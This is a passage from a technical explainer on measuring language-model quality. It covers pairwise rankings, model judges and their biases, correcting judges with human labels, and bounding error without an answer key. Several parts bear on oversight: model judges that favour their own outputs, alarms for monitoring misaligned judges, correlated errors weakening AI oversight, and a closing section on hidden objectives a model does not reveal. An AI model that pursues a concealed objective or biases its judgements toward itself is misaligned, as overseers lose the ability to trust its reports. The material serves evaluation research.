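Suppose chatbot A beats B in 75% of comparisons, and B beats C in two thirds. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results, because 6/(6 + 2) is 75% and 2/(2 + 1) is two thirds. They also predict that A will beat C in 6/7 of comparisons, or about 86%, which the measurer can check. Real results rarely fit perfectly, so software finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

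Strengths of 60, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities, so the ranking has no zero point. The comparisons would look the same whether all three chatbots were excellent or all were useless. Bias is a distance from a target, so the comparisons alone are not enough to calculate it.

People usually report the logarithms of the strengths and set their average to zero. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models and got 0.190 for Qwen, 0.052 for Llama, −0.060 for Gemma and −0.182 for Yi. Gemma's negative number means only that it did worse than the average of these four. If a much stronger family replaced Yi, Llama's number would fall even if Llama's answers stayed the same.

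Including a professional's work in the comparisons gives the ranking a fixed reference point, so the measurer can say how far each model is from the professional. But the size of that gap still depends on the judge, because careless mistakes make systems look more alike. Suppose a judge who prefers A to B 75% of the time presses the wrong button in 10% of comparisons. A's win rate drops to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and the estimated ratio of A's strength to B's drops from 3 to 2.3.

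Comparisons can still give information about variance. If the measurer enters several runs of one model as separate competitors, the spread of their estimated strengths, after allowing for error from the limited number of comparisons, shows how much quality varies from run to run.

### Using a model as the judge

A model judge is a language model that receives an output and scoring instructions and returns a score or a preference. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the trade-off that made these judges popular: people understand meaning but are slow and expensive, while older automatic measures are cheap but miss much of it. A model judge's scores estimate what that particular model would conclude from that prompt, and people might not agree.

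A common problem is that a judge's choice depends on the order of the answers. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders to judges that were older open models, with at most 72 billion parameters. The judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. Random choices would change only 50% of the time, so carelessness alone can't explain the result. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of being first, but it also turns every reversed pair into a tie, which discards any real preference the judge had.

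Length is harder to deal with. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. That could reflect a bias towards long answers, or longer answers could be more useful to doctors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length helps only when people don't share the judge's preference. On a set of news summaries where people rated longer ones more highly, the correction made the judge worse at identifying the best summaries.

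A judge that is weaker than the models it scores can reverse their ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for an extreme case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge answers 100 true-or-false questions, gets 80 right, and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more. It scores 90 because it matches the judge on those 80 and on the 10 questions that both get wrong. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it shares only 5 wrong answers with the judge and scores 85, even though it is more accurate than A.

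### What judge error does to bias and variance

Suppose the best possible score is 10, and a model's true scores over many runs average 7 with a variance of 1. The squared bias is (10 − 7)² = 9, so the total error is 9 + 1 = 10, and variance makes up 10% of it.

Now suppose a lenient judge adds 2 points to every score, plus random noise with a variance of 1. (For simplicity, this judge can give more than 10.) The average score rises to 9, so the squared bias falls to 1. The noise is independent of the true scores, so its variance adds to theirs and the total is 2. A harsh judge who subtracts 2 points, with the same noise, has the opposite effect on bias:

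| | True scores | Lenient judge | Harsh judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Bias² | 9 | 1 | 25 |
| Variance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error | 10 | 3 | 27 |
| Variance share | 10% | 67% | 7% |

The model's outputs are the same in all three columns, but its failures seem mostly random under the lenient judge and almost entirely consistent under the harsh one.

Judge error can also reduce variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that language models tend to avoid extreme marks. If a judge halves every score's distance from 5, an average of 7 becomes 6 and a variance of 1 becomes 0.25. The squared bias is then 16, and variance falls to less than 2% of the error.

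If the judge scores every output twice, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance of its random noise. For the lenient judge this is 1, and subtracting it from the measured variance of 2 gives the correct value, 1. Scoring twice can't reveal the 2 extra points, because both scores include them. It also can't reveal consistent reactions to particular outputs. If a judge always gives an extra point for bullet points, and the model uses them in only half of its runs, that preference adds to the measured variance however many times the judge rescores the answers.

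When a judge only accepts or rejects answers, its consistent mistakes count as bias in the model, just as a wrong answer key does. Its random mistakes can look like variance in the model. If a model's answers are always acceptable but the judge rejects a random 10% of them, variance makes up 90% of the measured error.

### Judges that favour outputs like their own

A judge that is equally lenient with every model distorts the estimates of their bias but does not change their ranking. A judge that favours one model also distorts the comparison between models.

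A judge's bias towards its own answers is difficult to measure, because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* had eight models each rank all eight models' answers to each question, without being told which model had written which. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

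Counting wins would have given a different impression because it ignores how other judges ranked the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, so the difference between its ranking and theirs was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above just 18.8% of competitors, but the other judges ranked that answer even lower.

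Marks and ranks could also give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It may mark all answers strictly, which could hide its preference for its own work.

Removing the rubric hardly changed the average preference, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%. Hiding the names is therefore not much of a safeguard. The study doesn't show how often the judges were wrong, because doctors had not finished rating the answers.

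Awuni and colleagues tested whether model judges favour answers from their own family, without letting any model judge its own answers. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others. Qwen answers, for example, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the rest. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, mostly picks up differences in quality. It made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, look neutral, although both got 7.6 points more support from their own family's judge than from the others.

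Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. This text was more predictable to them, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Not every experiment finds favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared answers from three models, subtracted the scores that people gave the same answers, and found no significant preference for any family. Subtracting human scores doesn't fully explain why the results differ, since Awuni and colleagues also allowed for human preferences on some of their comparisons and still found an effect. Favouritism probably depends on the models and the task. A panel of judges from several families is a sensible precaution, but the measurer still needs human labels to check whether the panel's average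 is right.

### Correcting a judge with a small human-labelled sample

Suppose people can label a few hundred outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, while a model judge can label thousands. Two methods use the human labels to correct the judge's overall acceptance rate.

One uses the judge's hit rate, which is the share of acceptable outputs that it accepts, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of unacceptable outputs that it also accepts. The rate at which the judge accepts outputs is

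judged rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their example is a judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. If this judge accepts 66% of all outputs, the true share of correct outputs is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 60%. Its acceptance rate overestimates the true share when that share is below 75% and underestimates it when it is above 75%.

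The other method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the judge's average mistake. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 outputs and accepts 80% of them. People label another 200, drawn at random from the same source, and accept 70%, while the judge accepts 80% of those 200. The judge is 10 percentage points too generous, so the estimate is

0.80 − (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.70

This happens to equal the human average. If the judge had accepted only 78% of the labelled outputs, that would suggest those outputs were slightly worse than usual, and the estimate would be 0.80 − (0.78 − 0.70) = 0.72.

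The benefit of using the judge is a smaller standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error. With human labels alone, it is √(0.70 × 0.30/200), or about 0.032. To find it for prediction-powered inference, suppose the judge and the people disagree on 14% of the labelled outputs. The judge accepts 24 that people reject and rejects 4 that people accept. Each disagreement is a difference of 1 or −1, so the average squared difference is 0.14. Subtracting the square of the average difference, 0.10² = 0.01, leaves a variance of 0.13. The standard error is then

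√(0.13/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/10,000) ≈ 0.026

Without the judge, people would have to label about 315 outputs to get the same precision, which is 115 more than they did. The saving shrinks as the judge and the people disagree more often. If they disagreed on more than about 22% of outputs, using the judge this way would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

A refinement avoids this by giving the judge's scores a weight. The weight can be zero if the judge is useless, and in this example the best value is about 0.73. Here is how the methods compare on the same data:

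| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.70 | 0.032 |
| Hit and false-alarm rates | 0.70 | 0.038 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.70 | 0.026 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 0.70 | 0.025 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction from hit and false-alarm rates. In this example, that correction is even less precise than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and for all seven, human labels alone would have given a more precise result than the correction. Stronger judges came closer to being useful, and on an easier benchmark even a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, was good enough.

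The correction from hit and false-alarm rates works even if the labelled sample has an unrepresentative mix of good and bad outputs. Suppose the sample contains 100 acceptable outputs and 100 unacceptable ones. The judge in the example has a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, so it accepts about 69% of this sample, compared with 50% for people. Prediction-powered inference would then give 0.80 − 0.19 = 0.61, which is wrong, while the other correction still gives 0.70. Drawing the labelled outputs at random avoids this problem.

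Both methods need care when comparing models, because a judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose a judge's false-alarm rate is 40% for two models, but its hit rate is 80% for model A and 90% for model B. A's true rate is 60% and B's is 55%, so the judge accepts 64% of A's outputs and 67.5% of B's. Correcting both with the rates for A gives estimates of 60% for A and 69% for B, which widens B's apparent lead from 3.5 points to about 9, even though A is better.

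Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal with real biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for the other. A difference as small as 0.09 also magnifies errors, because the formula divides by it, turning an error of 1 percentage point in the judged rate into an error of 11 points. Labelling some outputs from each model and checking this difference first would show whether the comparison is safe.

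### Correcting bias and variance

To separate bias from variance, people need to score at least two runs of each question in the labelled sample, because a corrected average alone isn't enough.

Suppose people score two runs 6 and 8 out of 10, so the runs miss the target by 4 and 2. Half the squared difference between the scores, (8 − 6)²/2 = 2, estimates the variance. The product of the misses, 4 × 2 = 8, estimates the squared bias. The two estimates add up to 10, the average of the squared misses, 16 and 4.

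The measurer can calculate the same two numbers, squared bias and variance, from the judge's scores on all the questions, then apply prediction-powered inference to each average. With the lenient judge from earlier, the averages would be 1 for squared bias and 2 for variance, while people's scores on the labelled questions would give 9 and 1. Subtracting the judge's average mistake from each number restores the values of 9 and 1, so variance's share of the error falls from 67% back to 10%. Random noise in people's scores would remain in the variance, so it helps to have two people score some of the same outputs.

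### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any unbiased correction of accept-or-reject verdicts can achieve with a randomly chosen labelled sample. It depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many outputs the judge scores, n human labels can become worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example with 200 labels, ρ² is 0.43, so the limit is 350.

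Their main result concerns judges that are no better than the model they are judging, meaning that they agree with the true verdict no more often than the model's outputs are acceptable. If this agreement is at least 50%, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

High agreement doesn't guarantee even that, because it can come from giving nearly every answer the same verdict. Suppose people accept 90% of a model's answers, and a judge agrees with them on 90% of the answers, rejects 5% that they accept, and accepts 5% that they reject. Its ρ² is only 0.20, so it makes 200 labels as informative as about 250. When most answers are good, a judge has to be very accurate to find the few bad ones without wrongly rejecting as many good ones.

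The limit is looser for better judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, using it can be equivalent to having up to four times as many labels. A judge can be this much more accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. In experiments with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw gains above a factor of two, and the clearest exceptions involved judging a much weaker model. Both judges and the models they evaluate have become far more capable since then.

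In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) supplement human labels with a judge's verdict, the model's stated confidence, comparisons with other models, and disagreement between judges. They estimate accuracy separately for groups of questions, such as each level of difficulty. Within each group, they compare these signals on the human-labelled questions with those on all the questions, and adjust the average human score for any difference. The adjustment averages zero whatever the signals are, so bad signals can't bias the result.

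The gain depends on how much of the variation in correctness the signals explain (R²) and on the fraction of questions with labels (π):

gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − π) × R²)

If people label 10% of the questions and the signals explain 60% of the variation, each label is worth about 2.2 labels used without the signals. Zhang and colleagues report efficiency gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times on eight benchmarks. The limit of two applies only to judges no better than the model they judge, so these gains don't contradict it. The benchmarks have fixed answers, and several are old and widely published, so a strong judge may already know many of the answers. Gains on essays or business plans could be much smaller.

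### Variation between judges

The corrections treat the judge as fixed, but choosing another judge could change the result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing measured how much by having three model judges classify 141 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, using five versions of the prompt, three temperatures and eight repeats of each combination.

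Disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance in the verdicts, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges agreed that about 94% of responses were safe, but disagreed about which of the borderline ones were. Better judges may not solve this, since these disagreements made up 61% of the variance when Messing used three leading models as judges. The percentages depend on the statistical model. An alternative gave 87% instead of 44%, but judge disagreement was the largest component under both.

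These results suggest spending money on more judges or more items before trying to perfect the prompt. Compared with one judge and one prompt, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going up to five prompts and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

Disagreement between model verdicts can also show which responses people need to check. In a separate test, Messing compared model judges with nine people on 50 responses about political institutions. The judges tended to be wrong on the responses where their verdicts varied most. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement with the human majority, compared with an average of 76% for a single judge, prompt and temperature. As with the lesson ratings, however, averaging does not remove any errors the judges share.

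### What the human labels must express

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) explain in *Large Language Models* that measuring with a model requires some human-labelled data. Without it, an estimate based directly on the model's labels is generally correct only if those labels contain no errors. In their tests on financial news and US legislation, switching models or prompts changed the size of the results and sometimes reversed their direction.

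A researcher might try to avoid collecting labels in two ways. The first is to make assumptions about the model's errors, but these would describe unobserved mistakes made by a system that nobody fully understands. The second is to define the quantity of interest as the model's verdict, but then every published result might need revising when a new model came out.

Their argument depends on researchers already having a satisfactory but expensive way to measure what they want. For open-ended work, finding one is often the hardest part. The labels must reflect the intended target, and no statistical correction can make them do so.

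Suppose people accept 70% of a chatbot's legal answers because the answers are clear and confident, but a lawyer with time to check them would accept only 50%. Prediction-powered inference using these people's labels would correct the model judge's estimate to 70%. More labels from the same people would narrow the confidence interval around 70%, making the wrong estimate look more certain.

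## Estimating error with no reference and no judge

Correcting a judge requires at least a small sample of trusted labels, and for some questions nobody can supply one. An unproved conjecture is either true or false, and a forecast for 2028 will turn out right or wrong, but nobody knows which yet. An evaluator who has only the models' answers can still prove that some errors exist and, with extra assumptions, estimate accuracy.

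### Lower bounds from disagreement

Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, and a model answers A in 18 of 30 runs, B in 7 and C in 5. If A is right, 12 runs are wrong. If anything else is right, more are. So

error rate ≥ 1 − share of the most common answer

which here is 1 − 0.6 = 40%. Averaging this figure over many questions gives a lower bound for the whole set.

Under the Brier score, which here is twice the error rate, these 30 answers have a variance of 0.56. The variance alone therefore shows that the error rate is at least 28%. The bound of 40% also includes 0.24, the smallest squared bias possible, whichever answer is right. The measurer has to merge equivalent answers such as "1/2" and "0.5" before counting, or the bound will be too high.

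When two models answer a question differently, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a fraction d of the questions, their error rates add up to at least d. With 30% disagreement, at least one model must have an error rate of 15% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of logic to monitor model judges. If every judge must be 90% accurate, the error rates of any two can add up to at most 20%, so a pair that disagrees on 30% of cases triggers an alarm because at least one judge must be below 90%. The alarm never goes off falsely, but it doesn't identify which judge is below 90%.

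Both bounds limit the error only from below, and both miss consistent mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89% of its samples on average, so its error rate was at least 11%. But the most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the bound was higher (18%), but the most common answer was wrong slightly less often (48%).

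Any measure based only on the spread of a model's answers, including kernel entropy, can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. Adding a second model doesn't always help, because both models can make the same error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong, and on some of them all 37 chose the same wrong option.

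Changing things that shouldn't matter can expose some consistent errors. Ding found that part of the models' consistency on GPQA came from the order of the options. Shuffling the options between runs turns that part of the bias into variance, which raises the lower bound. It doesn't expose errors that are unrelated to the order, such as a misconception about chemistry.

### What an independence assumption adds

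To get an estimate instead of a bound, the measurer can assume that the models' errors are independent, so that a mistake by one model makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. Suppose three models answer yes/no questions with unknown accuracies a, b and c. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 turns it into a product:

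2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Say the first and second models agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve the first model and dividing by the third leaves only a:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 is 0.8 and the first model's accuracy is 0.9. Substituting this back gives 0.8 for the second model and 0.7 for the third.

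The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both solutions fit because models that are usually wrong agree just as often as models that are usually right. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, therefore assume that most of the models do better than chance. Their method also works when models are more accurate on questions whose answer is "yes" than on those whose answer is "no", which the equations above don't allow for.

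The estimate breaks down if the models share a misconception. Suppose they behave as before on 90% of the questions but all give the wrong answer to the other 10%. They agree on every one of those, so their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%. Here are the accuracies that the equations now give, next to the true ones:

| | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | True accuracy if all three were right on the extra 10% |
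|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Second model | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Third model | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The last column describes models for which the extra questions are easy. These models would agree exactly as often as the models with the misconception, so no calculation based on agreement could distinguish the two cases.

Independence can fail without any misconception, because some questions are harder than others. If three models always get half of the questions right and guess on the other half, each has an accuracy of 75%. Each pair also agrees on 75% of questions, so the equations give an accuracy of 85%.

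Sometimes the result is impossible. Agreement rates of 90%, 90% and 80% would give one model an accuracy of about 102%, so either the errors aren't independent or there were too few questions. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) describes an evaluator that can raise a similar warning when errors are correlated. But the shared misconception in the table wouldn't trigger a warning, because the numbers it produces are plausible.

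The approach can work in practice. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined agreement with logical constraints, such as categories that can't both apply to the same thing, and came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four datasets. The approach has done less well with language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used a standard agreement method from 1979 to estimate the highest rate at which two models could both accept the same false statement. On statements about film reviews, the actual rate exceeded this estimated maximum for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

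### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Even unrelated models would probably match more often than that, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but the cause of shared mistakes doesn't matter for the agreement method. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

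Accurate models agree often just by being right, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the measure

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If two models with that accuracy instead agree on 91%, they exceed the expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were also more similar to one another by this measure.

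Newer models fail together too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

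Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group of models fails together. Suppose three models each fail half of a set of questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter. All three might fail together on the same quarter, and each might fail alone on one of the other quarters. Or all three might never fail together, and a different pair might fail on each of three quarters.

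Correlated errors limit what a larger panel can add. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined vote is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. By the same formula, an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but without an answer key nobody would know which one to believe.

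Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false statements that both accepted. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

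Part of the reason is that models with independent errors still make some of the same mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 20% of false statements, they are both wrong on

0.2 × 0.2 + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4% + 16% × ρ

of them. Removing the correlation altogether would still leave 4%. More accurate models would reduce both terms.

### Checking answers against rules

A consistency check tests whether a set of answers satisfies a rule that any correct set must satisfy. For example, exactly one of the statements "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" is true. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and the measurer can prove this without knowing which statement is true.

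Gorbett and colleagues extend this to pairs of models. If two models both accept both statements in a pair where only one is true, they must have accepted the same false one. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of statements and both accept the false statement in 10 pairs. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true statement, and in the other 4 they both reject it. The 6 contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%, though the real rate is 10%. The other 4 errors go undetected because accepting one statement and rejecting the other looks the same as a correct verdict. The verdicts alone can't give a higher lower bound, because they would be unchanged if the true and false statements were swapped.

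How many errors a check like this catches depends on how the models fail. Many of the 15 open models answered "yes" too readily, so they often accepted both statements, and contradictions revealed 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. Once the team adjusted for this bias, the figure fell to between 30% and 78%. For classifiers trained on both statements of each pair, it was as low as 5% on one dataset. Training had made their verdicts more consistent, so the remaining mistakes rarely produced a contradiction.

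### Testing probabilities: Latent Coherence

Probabilities must also be consistent with one another. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models against the law of total probability, which states that an event's probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is.

One of the test questions is about whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper has reported that it won't, and the prompt describes how reliable careful and careless sources are and how accurate this newspaper has been. From these records, the probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

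0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model's own probabilities should satisfy the same equation even if every one of them is inaccurate. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another, and then compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. The gap is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

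Other questions involved diagnosing a faulty pump, or judging a claim made up of several linked facts about invented people and companies. Some versions gave every number, while others used words such as "usually". A program could calculate the correct probability for every question, so Potash could also check whether consistent answers were accurate.

A gap can arise because the answers change with the wording or because the model's judgements really conflict. To separate these causes, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose the gaps for one question are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their variance, 0.04, measures rewording noise. The square of their mean, 0.09, measures lasting inconsistency. With the usual correction for a limited number of runs, it becomes

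0.09 − 0.04/3 = 0.077

and the square root is about 0.28. In the study, the averaging over questions comes before the square root.

This is again the split into squared bias and variance. It works without an answer key because the gap should be zero whatever the right answer is.

All figures below are in log-odds. The two middle columns use a smaller set of questions and a different kind of average, so their figures can be compared between models but not with the average gap.

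| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Lasting inconsistency (95% interval) | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 |
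| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but for different reasons. Most of GLM's gap came from rewording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce it. More of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings, and it varied from question to question, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it. The intervals are wide because these estimates use only 57 questions.

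The gaps were close to zero when the question was a plain calculation with every number given. They were largest for linked facts described in words, at 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most consistent models wrote the least, about 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, compared with 16,900 for DeepSeek. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, reasoning length was not correlated with the size of the gaps. Hägele and colleagues found more inconsistent errors in longer attempts at the same question, but they measured how much repeated answers varied, not whether related answers were consistent with each other.

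A large gap between the direct and calculated answers was a good warning of an inaccurate answer. In every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had at least twice the average error of those with a gap of 0.1 or less, and in one model nearly five times. This is partly arithmetic, because if the two answers are 0.5 apart, their errors must add up to at least 0.5. The gap doesn't show which answer is more accurate. When it was above 0.5, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

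A small gap was weaker evidence of accuracy. Answers with a gap of 0.1 or less still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model. Some of that error was unavoidable, because nobody could know exactly which number "usually" stood for.

The test also revealed a reasoning error. One question was about the share of batteries that would last if all were charged slowly. DeepSeek's answer was 67.35%, which was the share among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. Most of those came from a production line that made longer-lasting batteries. DeepSeek's own answers about the two production lines implied the correct figure, 60.5%.

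### Consistency and later accuracy

With forecasts, the measurer can eventually check whether consistent answers were also accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini against ten rules of probability. It measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents. At most one will pay out a dollar, so the trader makes at least 20 cents.

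Forecasters that broke the rules of probability more tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. The most informative rule was that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, must equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score, respectively. The simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. These results come from only a few forecasters, and better models may just be both more consistent and more accurate.

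Adjusting a model's forecasts to obey one consistency rule made the model break that rule less often, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies several of the rules perfectly. Consistency is therefore more informative about a system that nobody has trained or adjusted to pass the same checks.

The team also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. Researchers can compare forecasters on these now and find out later whether the more consistent ones were right.

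### When each method helps

| Method | When it helps | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one model's answers | Each question has one right answer and reruns are cheap | Mistakes the model repeats in every run |
| Disagreement between models | Several models of similar ability are available | Mistakes the models share |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | There is separate evidence that errors are independent | Shared mistakes, which it counts as correct answers |
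| Consistency checks | Each question has related questions linked by a firm rule | Wrong answers that fit together |

The two bounds from disagreement are worth calculating first because they assume only that each question has a single right answer. A high bound is enough to reject a set of answers, but a low one isn't evidence of accuracy, because it is compatible with any error rate. Consistency checks can find some of the mistakes that reruns and other models repeat, provided that the rule being checked really does link the related questions. For example, accepting both statements in a supposedly contradictory pair isn't a mistake if both are true.

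Estimates based on agreement need to be tested on similar questions that people have since answered. If the method estimates 90% accuracy on 200 such questions but the true accuracy is 80%, that is direct evidence that the models share mistakes in this field, and the estimate for the open questions is probably too high as well. The test is useful only if the models didn't see the answers in training. Even then, the open questions may be harder than the answered ones.

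## Finding and testing for an objective the model does not reveal

A model's hidden objective is an aim that shapes its behaviour but that it does not state. Such an objective is harder to identify than the answer to an open question, because the same behaviour can fit many objectives.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

Suppose a program moves along a number line, and every run starts at 0 and ends at 3. Measured against a target of 5, its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0, so it is consistently wrong, but measured against a target of 3, it makes no errors. More runs from 0 can't show which target the program has, if it has one, because they would all end at 3 either way.

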